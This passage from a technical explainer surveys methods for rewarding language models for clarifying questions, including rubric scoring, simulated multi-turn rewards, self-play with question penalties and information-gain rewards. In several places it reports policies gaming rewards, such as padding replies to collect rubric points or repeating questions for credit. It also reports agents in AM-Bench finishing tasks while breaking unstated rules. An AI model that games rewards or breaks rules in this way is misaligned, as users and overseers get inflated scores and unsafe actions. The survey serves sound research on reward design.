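| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
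|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the plain sum, without reducing coverage. An overall score for the whole list did just as well, so ending separate rewards for each item may matter more than requiring every item to hold. All the trained models remained well below the untrained one. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave ProRubric 20.3, the plain sum 14.4 and the untrained model 33.7.

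The appropriateness score fell under the plain sum, which is consistent with a penalty on questions because appropriateness includes criteria for seeking context. But only 4 of the 34 criteria are about seeking context, and long replies that bury the main advice could account for much of the fall. On the message about the baby's fever, the policy trained on the plain sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 and met both. A reply can meet the context criterion by giving conditional guidance without asking anything, so this isn't evidence that the ProRubric policy asked more questions. The researchers evaluated only single replies and name interactive dialogue as a next step because clarifying questions are essential in clinical consultations.

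The researchers also added a single criterion that required the reply to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the plain sum, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Its weight was large, between a fifth and a half of the original checklist's total. A criterion for asking clarifying questions might need similar weight to change what a policy learns. The criterion they added would probably count against a bare question, which doesn't answer what was asked.

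Grouping doesn't help the bare question about the landlord email unless the developer chooses the groups with missing information in mind. With the legal notice, handover and presentation groups used earlier, the question would score 0 even if the developer reworded the items to allow for missing details, because each group contains at least one item that only a letter can meet. The same rewording would raise the score of the letter with blanks from 0.08 to 1.00.

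The developer could instead put the date, the notice period and the ban on invented facts in their own group, worth 11 of the 24 points, and move the intention to leave to the handover group. The bare question would then score 0.46, the letter with blanks 1.00 and the invented letter 0.08. Adding a question to the invented letter would not raise its score, because the invented date would already make the 11-point group fail.

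This is the strongest protection against a stock question so far, but it also makes a mistaken verdict change the score more. If the judge missed the invented date when the letter came with a question, the score would jump from 0.08 to 0.54. The policy can also still raise its score by adding material that completes another group, since the group scores are added together. This may be why ProRubric's replies were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

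### Rewriting the request

*QUBRIC* (June 2026), by researchers mostly at Amazon, changes the request instead of the scoring rule. Several strong models answer the original request, and another model extracts the key points from their answers. It picks one or two and writes a self-contained scenario in which they are the only correct core answer. For example, "how much testosterone level are safe in mens" becomes a case about a sports doctor whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, has a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. A model then writes the rubric by comparing a strong reply with a weaker one from the policy. A filter keeps only requests where the policy's initial pass rate is between 20 and 50 percent.

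The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on original requests and on rewritten ones. On the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a test that compares replies in pairs, the model scored 71.0 before training, 68.6 after training on the original requests and 76.5 after training on the rewritten ones. With the original requests, replies grew 56 percent longer during training, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and contained 114 percent more hedging language. With the rewritten requests, they grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters.

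On these rounded figures, the second increase is about two thirds, so replies still grew in relative terms despite the rewriting. Much of the difference in length existed from the start, probably because the rewritten requests often include a limit such as two or three sentences. The researchers interpret the extra hedging as padding, but it could come from trying to cover several readings of a request, as in a branching answer. The comparison doesn't show whether either policy asked more questions, because a reply can hedge without asking one.

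The landlord request might become "I rent month to month from Mr Harris and am leaving on 31 August. My lease requires thirty days' notice. Write the email." The original rubric item for the date is now fair because the request includes it. A reply that only asks a question still gets almost nothing, and a letter with a blank date still loses points, but both now deserve those scores. However, the policy is no longer trained on requests that call for a question. It might even learn to expect the date in every request, which would be a problem when a real user leaves it out.

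In one example of a failed rewrite, a model working without key points turned a request for a presentation on software testing into a question about the exact wording of a definition in a particular glossary. The rubric then required the reply to state that it had no access to the glossary. All four sampled replies failed this item, so the policy could learn nothing from it. *QUBRIC* is designed to avoid such items, but in this case that means giving up one of the few criteria in any of these methods that reward a model for admitting that it lacks something it needs.

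A stock question earns nothing under a rubric for a complete request, and it can lose points if the request limits the reply's length. A developer who rewrites every request would still need to penalize invented facts, because rewriting doesn't prevent them. When the researchers trained a shopping assistant with rubrics written for each request, its rate of made-up product identifiers was 29.5 percent, compared with 11.3 percent under a reward based only on automatic checks. Adding five criteria that applied to every request lowered the rate to 7.7 percent.

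One possible compromise is to train on both versions of a request. The complete version would keep the ordinary rubric and add a penalty for needless questions, while the version without the date would use the reworded items. A policy that added the same question to every reply would then lose points on half of its training requests.

### Before the user replies

All four repairs keep the reward single-turn, so "What date are you leaving?" and "How much notice does your lease require?" both earn their points as soon as the policy asks them. The tenant surely knows the date, but may have lost the lease and not know the notice period. The clinical reasoning rubric explicitly counts an adequate request for information even if the patient can't supply it, and the evaluator records separately whether the patient did. This is a fair way to assess reasoning, but as a training reward it would give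 full credit to questions that users can't answer.

Judges and users may also value different questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which studied members of the public asking about their own health, says it is unclear how well a rater's later judgement reflects the preferences of the person who asked. It also cites a study in which telling models to ask clarifying questions unexpectedly made them perform worse. A single-turn reward can therefore measure only whether a question looks useful, not whether it helped.

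## What changes when the reward comes after the user has replied?

If the judge grades the conversation after the tenant has given the date, it can compare a letter with a guessed date to a letter with the real one. Such a multi-turn reward doesn't need a checklist item for asking, because a question earns credit only if it leads to a better letter, however useful it looks. Even a useful question takes up the user's time, so the reward should favour asking only when the expected improvement is worth that time.

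### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a model can either guess a missing detail or ask for it. The guess is right with probability p. The final reply scores H if the detail is right and L if it is wrong, so the average score for guessing is

guess = pH + (1 − p)L

A question costs the user some effort, which takes c off the score. The user can and will answer with probability a, called the answerability. If the user answers, the model has the right detail and scores H. Otherwise it has to guess after all:

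ask = aH + (1 − a)(pH + (1 − p)L) − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking is better when

a(1 − p)(H − L) > c

The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong, times the damage a wrong guess does, times the chance that the user can prevent it. Take H = 0.9, L = 0.4 and c = 0.1. If the user always answers, the model should ask when p is below 0.8. If the user answers 60 percent of the time, the limit drops to about 0.67, and at 20 percent or less a question is never worth asking. The table shows the average scores for four values of p.

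| Chance that the guess is right | Guess | Ask, user always answers | Ask, user answers 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The landlord email belongs near the top of the table, because a model is unlikely to guess the leaving date. The Model Spec's question about colleges in Rochester probably belongs near the bottom, since most people who ask it mean the city in New York.

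Some defend checklist rewards by arguing that a model should lose points for asking, because people come to it for answers. Judging by the formula, this is often right. The case for guessing is even stronger if the model states its assumption. Suppose the tenant always notices and corrects a wrong date, and the only harm is a delay that lowers the score by 0.15. A wrong guess then scores 0.75 instead of 0.4, and asking is better only when p is below one third. If the tenant might send the letter without checking the date, that threshold rises again.

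But a single-turn reward ranks the two responses the same way at every value of p. The original landlord rubric scores the letter with the invented date 0.70 and the bare question 0.05, however likely the date is to be right. The version with reworded items scores them 0.35 and 0.40, so the question always ranks higher. A developer could write a different rubric for each request, but would have to estimate p, a and c each time.

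In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from an answer before subtracting the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without training them. The method prompts a model to list what the user might want, assign each possibility a probability, and simulate answers to several candidate questions. The model asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting its cost, and stops when no question has a positive net gain.

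Their experiments include a guessing game in which naming the right animal is worth 1 point and a diagnosis task in which naming the right disease is worth 10. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0, and each question carries a 0.1-point penalty but always reveals the right answer. By the formula, asking is then worthwhile below 90 percent confidence about the animal and below 99 percent about the disease, so no fixed confidence threshold suits both tasks. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

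The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the model uses the user's answer well. In *FinInteract*, GPT-4o often failed to do so. A reward based on the final result automatically accounts for these failures, because asking a question doesn't improve the result if the model can't use the answer.

### Labels that wait for the answer

Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed this kind of grading in 2024, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that models rarely ask because annotators compare replies before the user has responded, and so prefer a complete answer based on a presumption to an incomplete exchange. Their double-turn labels work as follows:

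1. The model writes several clarifying questions and a direct answer to the same request.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different expected answer in mind, reply to every question.
3. The model answers each user in light of that user's reply.
4. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer.
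5. The scores determine which of two replies counts as better. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose four users ask "Who played Annie?", each about a different film version. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 0.25. Asking "Which version do you mean?" can score 1.00. Asking "Do you mean the main character?" doesn't help the model identify the version, so it will probably also score 0.25 and lose the tie to the direct answer.

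The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable and the worse one less so. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which Su and Cardie also used. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much a system's answers overlap with the expected ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
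|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the idea because both systems learned from the same sampled questions and differed only in how those questions were ranked. Ranking by outcome added 4.4 to 5.6 points, whereas the single-turn reward model made one of the three models slightly worse than before preference training.

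All the systems in these two rows ask every time, so the comparison shows only that the labels help a model choose a better question. The researchers also trained models that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56 percent of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. It did better at recognising unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly without help (61.9 against 55.4 percent).

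The tie rule explains some of this. It amounts to setting c just above zero, because a question wins if it helps even slightly more users than the direct answer does. The resulting labels favour asking even when the gain is too small to justify the interruption. Asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. The simulated user has access to the expected answer, so its replies may contain hints that a real user couldn't give, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer.

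### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Double-turn labels need a short expected answer and stop after one question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the approach to longer conversations and open-ended work. To score a reply, they have a user simulator continue the conversation from that point several times, then average the results:

reward for a reply = average over continuations of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

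Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as a finished article or a set of tests for code. A judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the user has to read or write, up to a maximum of 1. This penalty serves as c, although it applies to long answers as well as to questions.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the timing of the reward changes which reply scores higher. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat capital letters or common words. Reply A is a complete function that converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Reply B asks about the user's preferences first. A judge that rated only immediate helpfulness preferred A. A test of the immediate result gave both replies zero,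 since A's code was wrong and B had no code. When the reward included the next two or three turns, B scored far higher, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often the ranking changes.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and a version trained with DPO on conversations simulated while training ran.

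| Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Documents: thousands of tokens per conversation | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: thousands of tokens per conversation | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

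Interactivity improved most, but it was part of the training reward, so this mainly shows that the training worked as intended. Task success improved less. In mathematics, the trained model scored four percentage points higher than the instructed model, which is eight more correct answers if the test covered all 200 problems. But the trained model also produced fewer tokens per conversation, so longer conversations don't explain these gains.

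Wu and colleagues tested the timing of the reward more directly in a separate experiment on documents. They trained some versions of the model on immediate rewards, including one that combined task success, efficiency and interactivity but ignored later turns. Versions trained on simulated continuations did better on all three measures. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the resources used for simulation.

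The trained model also asked more clarifying questions on a task it wasn't trained on. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4 percent for GPT-4o. But it also did so on 27.7 percent of the unambiguous ones, compared with 4.4 percent. If guessing when a question is ambiguous and asking when it isn't count as equally bad mistakes, the trained model does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38 percent of questions are ambiguous. If a wrong guess does more harm than a needless question, that threshold is lower.

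Wu and colleagues also tested the model with real people, which is rare in this field. They recruited 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4 percent less time. They also spent 15.6 percent less time than those who used the model instructed to ask. One participant said the trained assistant made people think of things they had never thought of, while another complained of having to repeat information.

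This is good evidence that people can benefit from a model that asks more questions, at least when they are writing something personal and have only a rough idea of what they want. It is weaker evidence about how much questions inconvenience people in everyday use. Participants had to take at least eight turns, so an early question didn't keep them from finishing sooner, as it might for someone who just wants a short email. The study also had no assistant trained on single-turn rewards, so we can't separate the effect of the multi-turn reward from that of additional training in general.

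### A stated price for asking

CollabLLM fixes the trade-off between success and effort during training. But the right trade-off varies, since someone dictating a message in a car may not want to answer questions or listen to four alternatives. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include the costs in the prompt and train one policy to adjust to them:

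reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and α is the penalty for asking a question. The policy should therefore ask if the expected gain in accuracy from the user's reply is more than α points. This is the earlier condition on a different scale, with a(1 − p)(H − L) as the expected gain.

The policy can also give a branching answer, which takes extra words but avoids asking a question. One of the paper's examples is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose a correct answer scores 100, a wrong one 0, and covering both teams takes ten extra words. The table shows the average rewards, leaving out the words that every answer needs.

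| Chance of the likelier reading | α | β | Guess | Question | Branching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 50 | 80 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 90 | 80 | 50 |

Each of the three replies wins in one row.

Training uses self-play, with one model as the user and another as the assistant. Berant and colleagues generate many conversations for each question under different penalties, fine-tune the assistant on the best ones, then repeat with the improved assistant. They average the rewards over all readings of the question before choosing between guessing, asking and branching, because otherwise the assistant would learn from lucky guesses. If the user happens to mean the men's team, a guess of "men's" scores 100, while a conversation with a question scores only 98 at α = 2. Averaged over the readings, guessing scores 50 and asking 98. Without averaging,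 the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions after one round was −11.5 instead of 2.0, though the difference was small on a second dataset.

The trained policy, based on the small model Gemma 2 9B, asked less often as the penalty on questions rose. On AmbigQA it asked in 54.8 percent of conversations with no penalty, 42.7 percent at α = 2 and 18.3 percent at α = 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same penalties in its prompt but no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 23.6 to 49.6 percent. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 33.9 to 22.4 percent.

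The second dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial documents. The results for fixed strategies show why neither always asking nor never asking is a good rule. Rewards are averaged over all the penalties.

| Strategy | Reward, ambiguous | Accuracy, ambiguous | Reward, unambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 42.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Always ask first | 45.5 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 68.9 |
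| Trained policy | 54.3 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 79.5 |

Asking a clarifying question every time raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by more than ten points, but the average burden on the user was about seven points, which offset most of the benefit. On unambiguous questions, asking lowered accuracy slightly and still burdened the user. The trained policy did better than always asking or never asking, partly because fine-tuning also improved its answers in other ways.

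The policy's individual decisions were less reliable than its overall rates. When α, the penalty for asking, rose from 0 to 20, the best choice for some questions changed from asking for clarification to not asking. The policy made the right change in 62 percent of these cases on PACIFIC and 45 percent on AmbigQA. The method also doesn't specify how to set the penalty. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, but they didn't try this.

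### Crediting a question that nobody answers

All these methods need someone to reply to the question. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate what a question is worth without simulating a reply. They study agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Their benchmark has 48 tasks, each in a fully specified version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information. In one task, the full version tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version without a goal names the file but doesn't say what to do with it.

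Nobody answers the agents' questions in this benchmark. An agent that stops and asks for the goal usually leaves the task unfinished and so fails, much as a bare question fails the landlord rubric. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues replace the result of any run that contains a question with the average result of the same system on the fully specified task:

corrected success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

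Here C is 1 if the agent asked at least one question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of three fully specified runs that succeeded. If an agent asks what to do with the file, fails because it gets no reply, and succeeds in two of the three fully specified runs, its corrected score is 0.67 instead of 0.

Over 20,160 runs with five recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, success averaged 76.5 percent on fully specified tasks and 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. The correction raised success on tasks with a missing goal to 36.6 percent. When the missing information was a restriction, such as a rule against opening private files, success rose only from 0 to 3.2 percent. The agents rarely asked about restrictions, presumably because a task without a stated rule doesn't look incomplete. They usually finished the work but broke the rule, and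 a reward for useful questions can't help if the agent never asks them.

The correction generously assumes that the user supplies everything missing, including details the agent didn't ask about, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known them from the start. It also ignores the burden of the exchange and any rules the agent broke before asking. In the earlier formula, this means that a is 1, c is 0 and H is the success rate on the full task. If users answered only 60 percent of the time and the other runs kept their original results, the gain for missing goals would shrink from 24.1 to about 14.5 percentage points.

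Huang and colleagues use the estimate to compare systems without depending on the habits of one simulated user, and it suits that purpose. It would make a poor training reward because C records only whether the agent asked, so "What do you want?" would earn as much as a request for the missing detail.

### Which turn earned the reward?

Running the conversation to its end solves the problem of grading too early, but the final reward doesn't show how much each question contributed. Suppose the policy asks the tenant "Is your landlord a person or a company?", then "What date are you leaving?", and then writes a good letter that earns a reward of 0.9. The second question made the letter possible, and the first contributed almost nothing.

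Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every word of a single reply the same advantage, and it does the same with every turn of a conversation. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler training method with the same property. The method fine-tunes a model on recorded conversations and weights every turn by the final reward, so both questions to the tenant would become more probable to the same degree.

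They also point out that a model rewarded only for its final answer could go on asking questions forever, since each reply makes a correct answer a little more likely. They propose multiplying the reward by a number below 1 for every question. With a factor of 0.9, a question that improves the quality of the letter from 0.65 to 0.90 raises the reward from 0.65 to 0.81 (0.90 × 0.9). A second question that improves the quality to 0.95 lowers the reward to about 0.77 (0.95 × 0.9²). This discourages long series of questions, but it lowers the reward for the whole conversation and doesn't identify which question was unnecessary.

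The opposite error is to punish a good question for a later mistake. If the policy asks for the date and then misspells the landlord's name or forgets the deposit, the low final reward also makes the question less likely. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "honorable failures", where the model gets the right information but fails the task. If every conversation in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from any of them, including those with good questions.

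With enough samples, some of these errors average out. A pointless question will turn up in bad conversations about as often as in good ones, so its average advantage should be close to zero. But simulating conversations takes a lot of compute, and the problem gets worse as they get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes agent tasks with between 10 and more than 100 turns. *TRACE* (2026) analyses one task in which a search agent found the fees it needed, then searched the page for a phrase copied from the question, found no match and answered 0. A single low reward would count against the search that found the fees as much as against the one that misled the agent.

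Double-turn labels and CollabLLM avoid much of this problem because they compare different replies at the same point in a conversation. When the tenant's request is the same and only the next reply differs, a difference in the average result is due to that reply. The drawback is that each candidate reply needs its own simulated continuations, preferably several, because a single one might go well or badly by chance.

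In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) show that a policy may learn little about asking from the final result alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on PACIFIC, using a simulated user who knew what the question meant. One version received a reward only for the accuracy of its final answer. A well-formed question carried no penalty, so by the formula above the policy should have asked whenever its guess might be wrong and the reply could help, but it asked for clarification on only about 8.7 percent of the ambiguous questions.

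Credit assignment is probably not the only reason. Before reinforcement learning, the model asked no clarifying questions in the test, and training used groups of only five conversations, so most early groups probably contained no clarifying question to learn from. A second version also received a bonus for asking for clarification when the dataset labelled the user's question as ambiguous, and a penalty for answering an ambiguous question without asking or for asking about a clear one. It asked for clarification on 76.3 percent of the ambiguous questions, but also on 16.7 percent of the clear ones, up from 3.5 percent. Adding a separate reward for each clarifying question, based on how much the user's reply helped, raised the two rates to 87.3 and 26.0 percent. Accuracy rose from 0.683 with the final reward alone to 0.744 with the bonus and penalty and 0.795 with both additions, though each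 figure comes from a single training run.

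## How can the question itself be scored?

Developers can give a question its own reward if they know what the request left out or what the right answer was. The reward then depends on what the question asks for, or on how much the user's reply helps, so a useful question and a pointless one in the same conversation get different scores. Developers rarely know these things about real requests, so most start with complete requests and remove details, keeping a record of what is missing.

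### A rubric of missing facts

AskBench, by Zhao and colleagues, uses rubrics that list what the policy still needs to find out, whereas an ordinary rubric lists what a good answer contains. A language model removes details from a test question and writes down everything it removed, and that list is the rubric.

For the 65-year-old man with chest pain, the rubric includes his age, his history of diabetes and hypertension, the sudden onset of the pain, and the details of his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers checked the rubrics for 50 shortened questions and found that 45 were complete or nearly so. One recurring fault was including a detail that didn't decide the answer.

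During training, a judge model both grades the conversation and plays the user. It can see the original question, the right answer and the rubric, none of which the policy sees. Each turn runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a reply.
2. The judge decides whether the reply is a question or a final answer.
3. If it is a question, the judge marks which rubric items it asks about and answers it as the user.
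4. If it is a final answer, the judge compares it with the right one.

| Turn | What the policy does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks about none of the missing items | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Suppose the chest pain rubric has only those four items, the correct diagnosis is a heart attack, and the conversation lasts three turns. The policy first asks "How long has the pain lasted, and what does the ECG show?", which covers two items and earns 0.8. It then asks "Does the patient have any long-term illnesses?", which covers one more and earns another 0.8. Its final answer, a heart attack, earns 1.0, for a total of 2.6 if we add the turn rewards. If the policy had opened with "Can you tell me more?"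 instead, the first turn would have earned −0.8 and the total would be 1.0. If it had guessed a heart attack straight away, it would have earned −2.0, even though the guess was right.

The formula scores only the latest question, without accounting for what the user has already revealed. A policy that asked for all four details on the first turn and the same four again on the second would earn 1.0 each time and finish with 3.0. Taken literally, the formula also gives −2.0 for answering on the second turn, even when the first question has already drawn out every detail. Both features favour extra questions, which may partly explain why the trained model sometimes keeps asking when it has all it needs.

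*Ask, Condition or Abstain (2026)* uses a simpler scheme for mathematics problems with a missing premise. It rewards replies by type. Asking for the premise gets the highest reward, a conditional answer (a formula with a letter in place of the missing number) gets less, and silently inventing a number gets a low reward. The ranking is the same for every problem, so asking earns more than giving the formula even if the user doesn't know the number or could easily put it in.

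### Better questions or better answers?

On AskMind, the part of AskBench whose questions have missing details, this training raised accuracy from 0.332 to 0.615 and coverage from 0.214 to 0.679. Coverage is the share of answered questions for which the model first obtained every missing detail.

Some of the gain in accuracy is unrelated to asking. AskMind takes 100 questions from each of four tests, and the model's average score on the complete versions of those tests also rose, from about 0.56 to 0.74. Its accuracy on shortened questions was about 60 percent of its accuracy on complete ones before training and about 83 percent afterwards. This comparison is rough because AskMind uses only a sample of each test, but it suggests that the model learned to recover much of the missing information.

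Higher coverage doesn't always come with higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7 percent of the shortened questions correctly, although it obtained all the missing details in only 12.4 percent of cases. Zhao and colleagues also trained a second model on questions with false premises, using rubrics that list the claims to correct. On AskMind, its coverage was 0.807, well above the first model's, but its accuracy was almost the same (0.617). Many of the missing details evidently make little difference to the answer, but the reward gives them all equal credit.

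The rewards for asking are also less reliable than those for answering. When three judge models graded the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed on 96 to 98 percent of verdicts on final answers but only 60 to 80 percent of verdicts on earlier turns. If two judges disagree about whether a vague question covers any item on the list, one gives it 0.8 and the other −0.8, a difference nearly as large as that between a right and a wrong final answer.

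### Counting what the user reveals

A developer can avoid paying for repeated questions by giving credit for new information in the user's reply. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, do this with a method called DialogGRPO. They divide each complete request into goals and details, then hide some of them. "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". The reward for a question has two parts:

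reward = α × (new details revealed, up to a limit) + average value of the conversations that could follow

The value of a conversation is a score for how well its final answer covers the original request, minus a small penalty for each turn. A question that reveals nothing new gets slightly less than the average value at that point, because it uses up a turn.

The researchers work all this out before training. A strong model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, a simulated user answers them, and the program maps where each one leads. Paths that reveal the same facts in a different order merge. For the landlord email, asking for the date and then the notice period leads to the same point as asking in the reverse order. The policy learns from comparisons between questions at the same point, which largely solves the credit assignment problem.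 The trained model asked for missing information on more than 88 percent of the vague requests.

Counting still treats a leaving date and a forwarding address as equally useful. Pranav M R and colleagues instead measure how much each answer improves the result. With a fixed number of questions and a patient simulated user, training raised the share of the missing value that their model recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. But when the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and left some of that value unrecovered.

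### How far the reply moves a prediction

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues trained on the financial questions in PACIFIC, needs no list of missing details. It measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model, whose parameters no longer change, gives to the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

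reward for the question = 0.3 × gain

Before multiplying, the program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0. PACIFIC includes the question "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the right answer is 73,260. The probabilities below are invented.

| User's reply | P without reply | P with reply | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
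| "As of December 31, 2019" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward" | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A reply that points to the wrong year | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The first two replies are from real test conversations. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?", got the first reply and answered correctly. A model that had only been prompted to ask wrote "Could you provide more context?", got the second reply and answered 131,028.

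Because the formula uses logarithms, it rewards relative changes in probability. A reply that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.05 has a gain of 1.61 and earns 0.48, twice as much as the reply about 2019, even though the model would still almost certainly answer incorrectly.

Li and colleagues freeze the scoring model so that the reward for an identical exchange doesn't change every time training updates the policy. When they used the current policy to score, accuracy was 0.607 rather than 0.795, and the policy asked for clarification on 23.3 percent of the ambiguous questions rather than 87.3 percent.

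The gain alone didn't make the policy ask often. When Li and colleagues left out their bonus for asking about ambiguous questions, the policy asked about only 17.1 percent of them and its accuracy was 0.736. Its questions also failed about twice as often, typically because it answered its own question before the user could reply or restated the request without asking anything. The bonus is small, at 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous question and −0.30 for the wrong choice, but it requires a label for every training request.

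The results hold up reasonably well with other models. Retrained with the same settings, Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 3.1 percent of the clear ones. Its accuracy was 0.774, while Berant and colleagues reported 0.726 for their policy on the same base model, although the two tests differed in other ways.

The scoring model may not always need to be frozen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model in training score its own questions, reasoning that the reward should reflect what that model has learned. Their small model asks follow-up questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. The reward is the rise in the probability the model assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. Across 165 tasks, average success rose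 from 15.4 percent without questions to 17.8 percent with them. The gain is modest, and the researchers didn't test a frozen version of the scoring model for comparison.

They found that the simulated user has to be strict. If it reveals its goal in response to any question, "Can you tell me more?" raises the probability as much as a precise question does, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer precise questions. Their simulated user therefore reveals details only when the question is specific and relevant.

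### Questions that matter and that users can answer

Researchers can test more directly which details matter in software projects, because automated tests can check whether a repair works. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with such tests. The researchers read experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified reports and sorted the missing information into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then wrote three versions of each of 500 reports, leaving out different categories of information. On 700 of these versions, a coding agent succeeded 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent with the full reports.

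They measured the importance of each category with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Suppose the predicted success rate is 20 percent with neither error messages nor implementation details, 40 percent with error messages alone, 30 percent with implementation details alone, and 44 percent with both. Error messages add 20 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, so their value is the average, 17. Implementation details add 10 or 4, so their value is 7.

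In the study, error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. The researchers argue that the details people leave out most often aren't the most important ones, but their figures conflict. In their table, error information is missing from 65 percent of the underspecified reports and expected behaviour from 33 percent, while in their text the two figures are reversed. If the table is right, the most important category is also the one most often missing.

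A question about an important category is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers count a question as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. A user can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying an error log, but "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the program's inner workings. The test is sometimes strict. It counted a question about whether stray spaces also appeared in the web version of a document as unanswerable, though the user could presumably have checked.

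The reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

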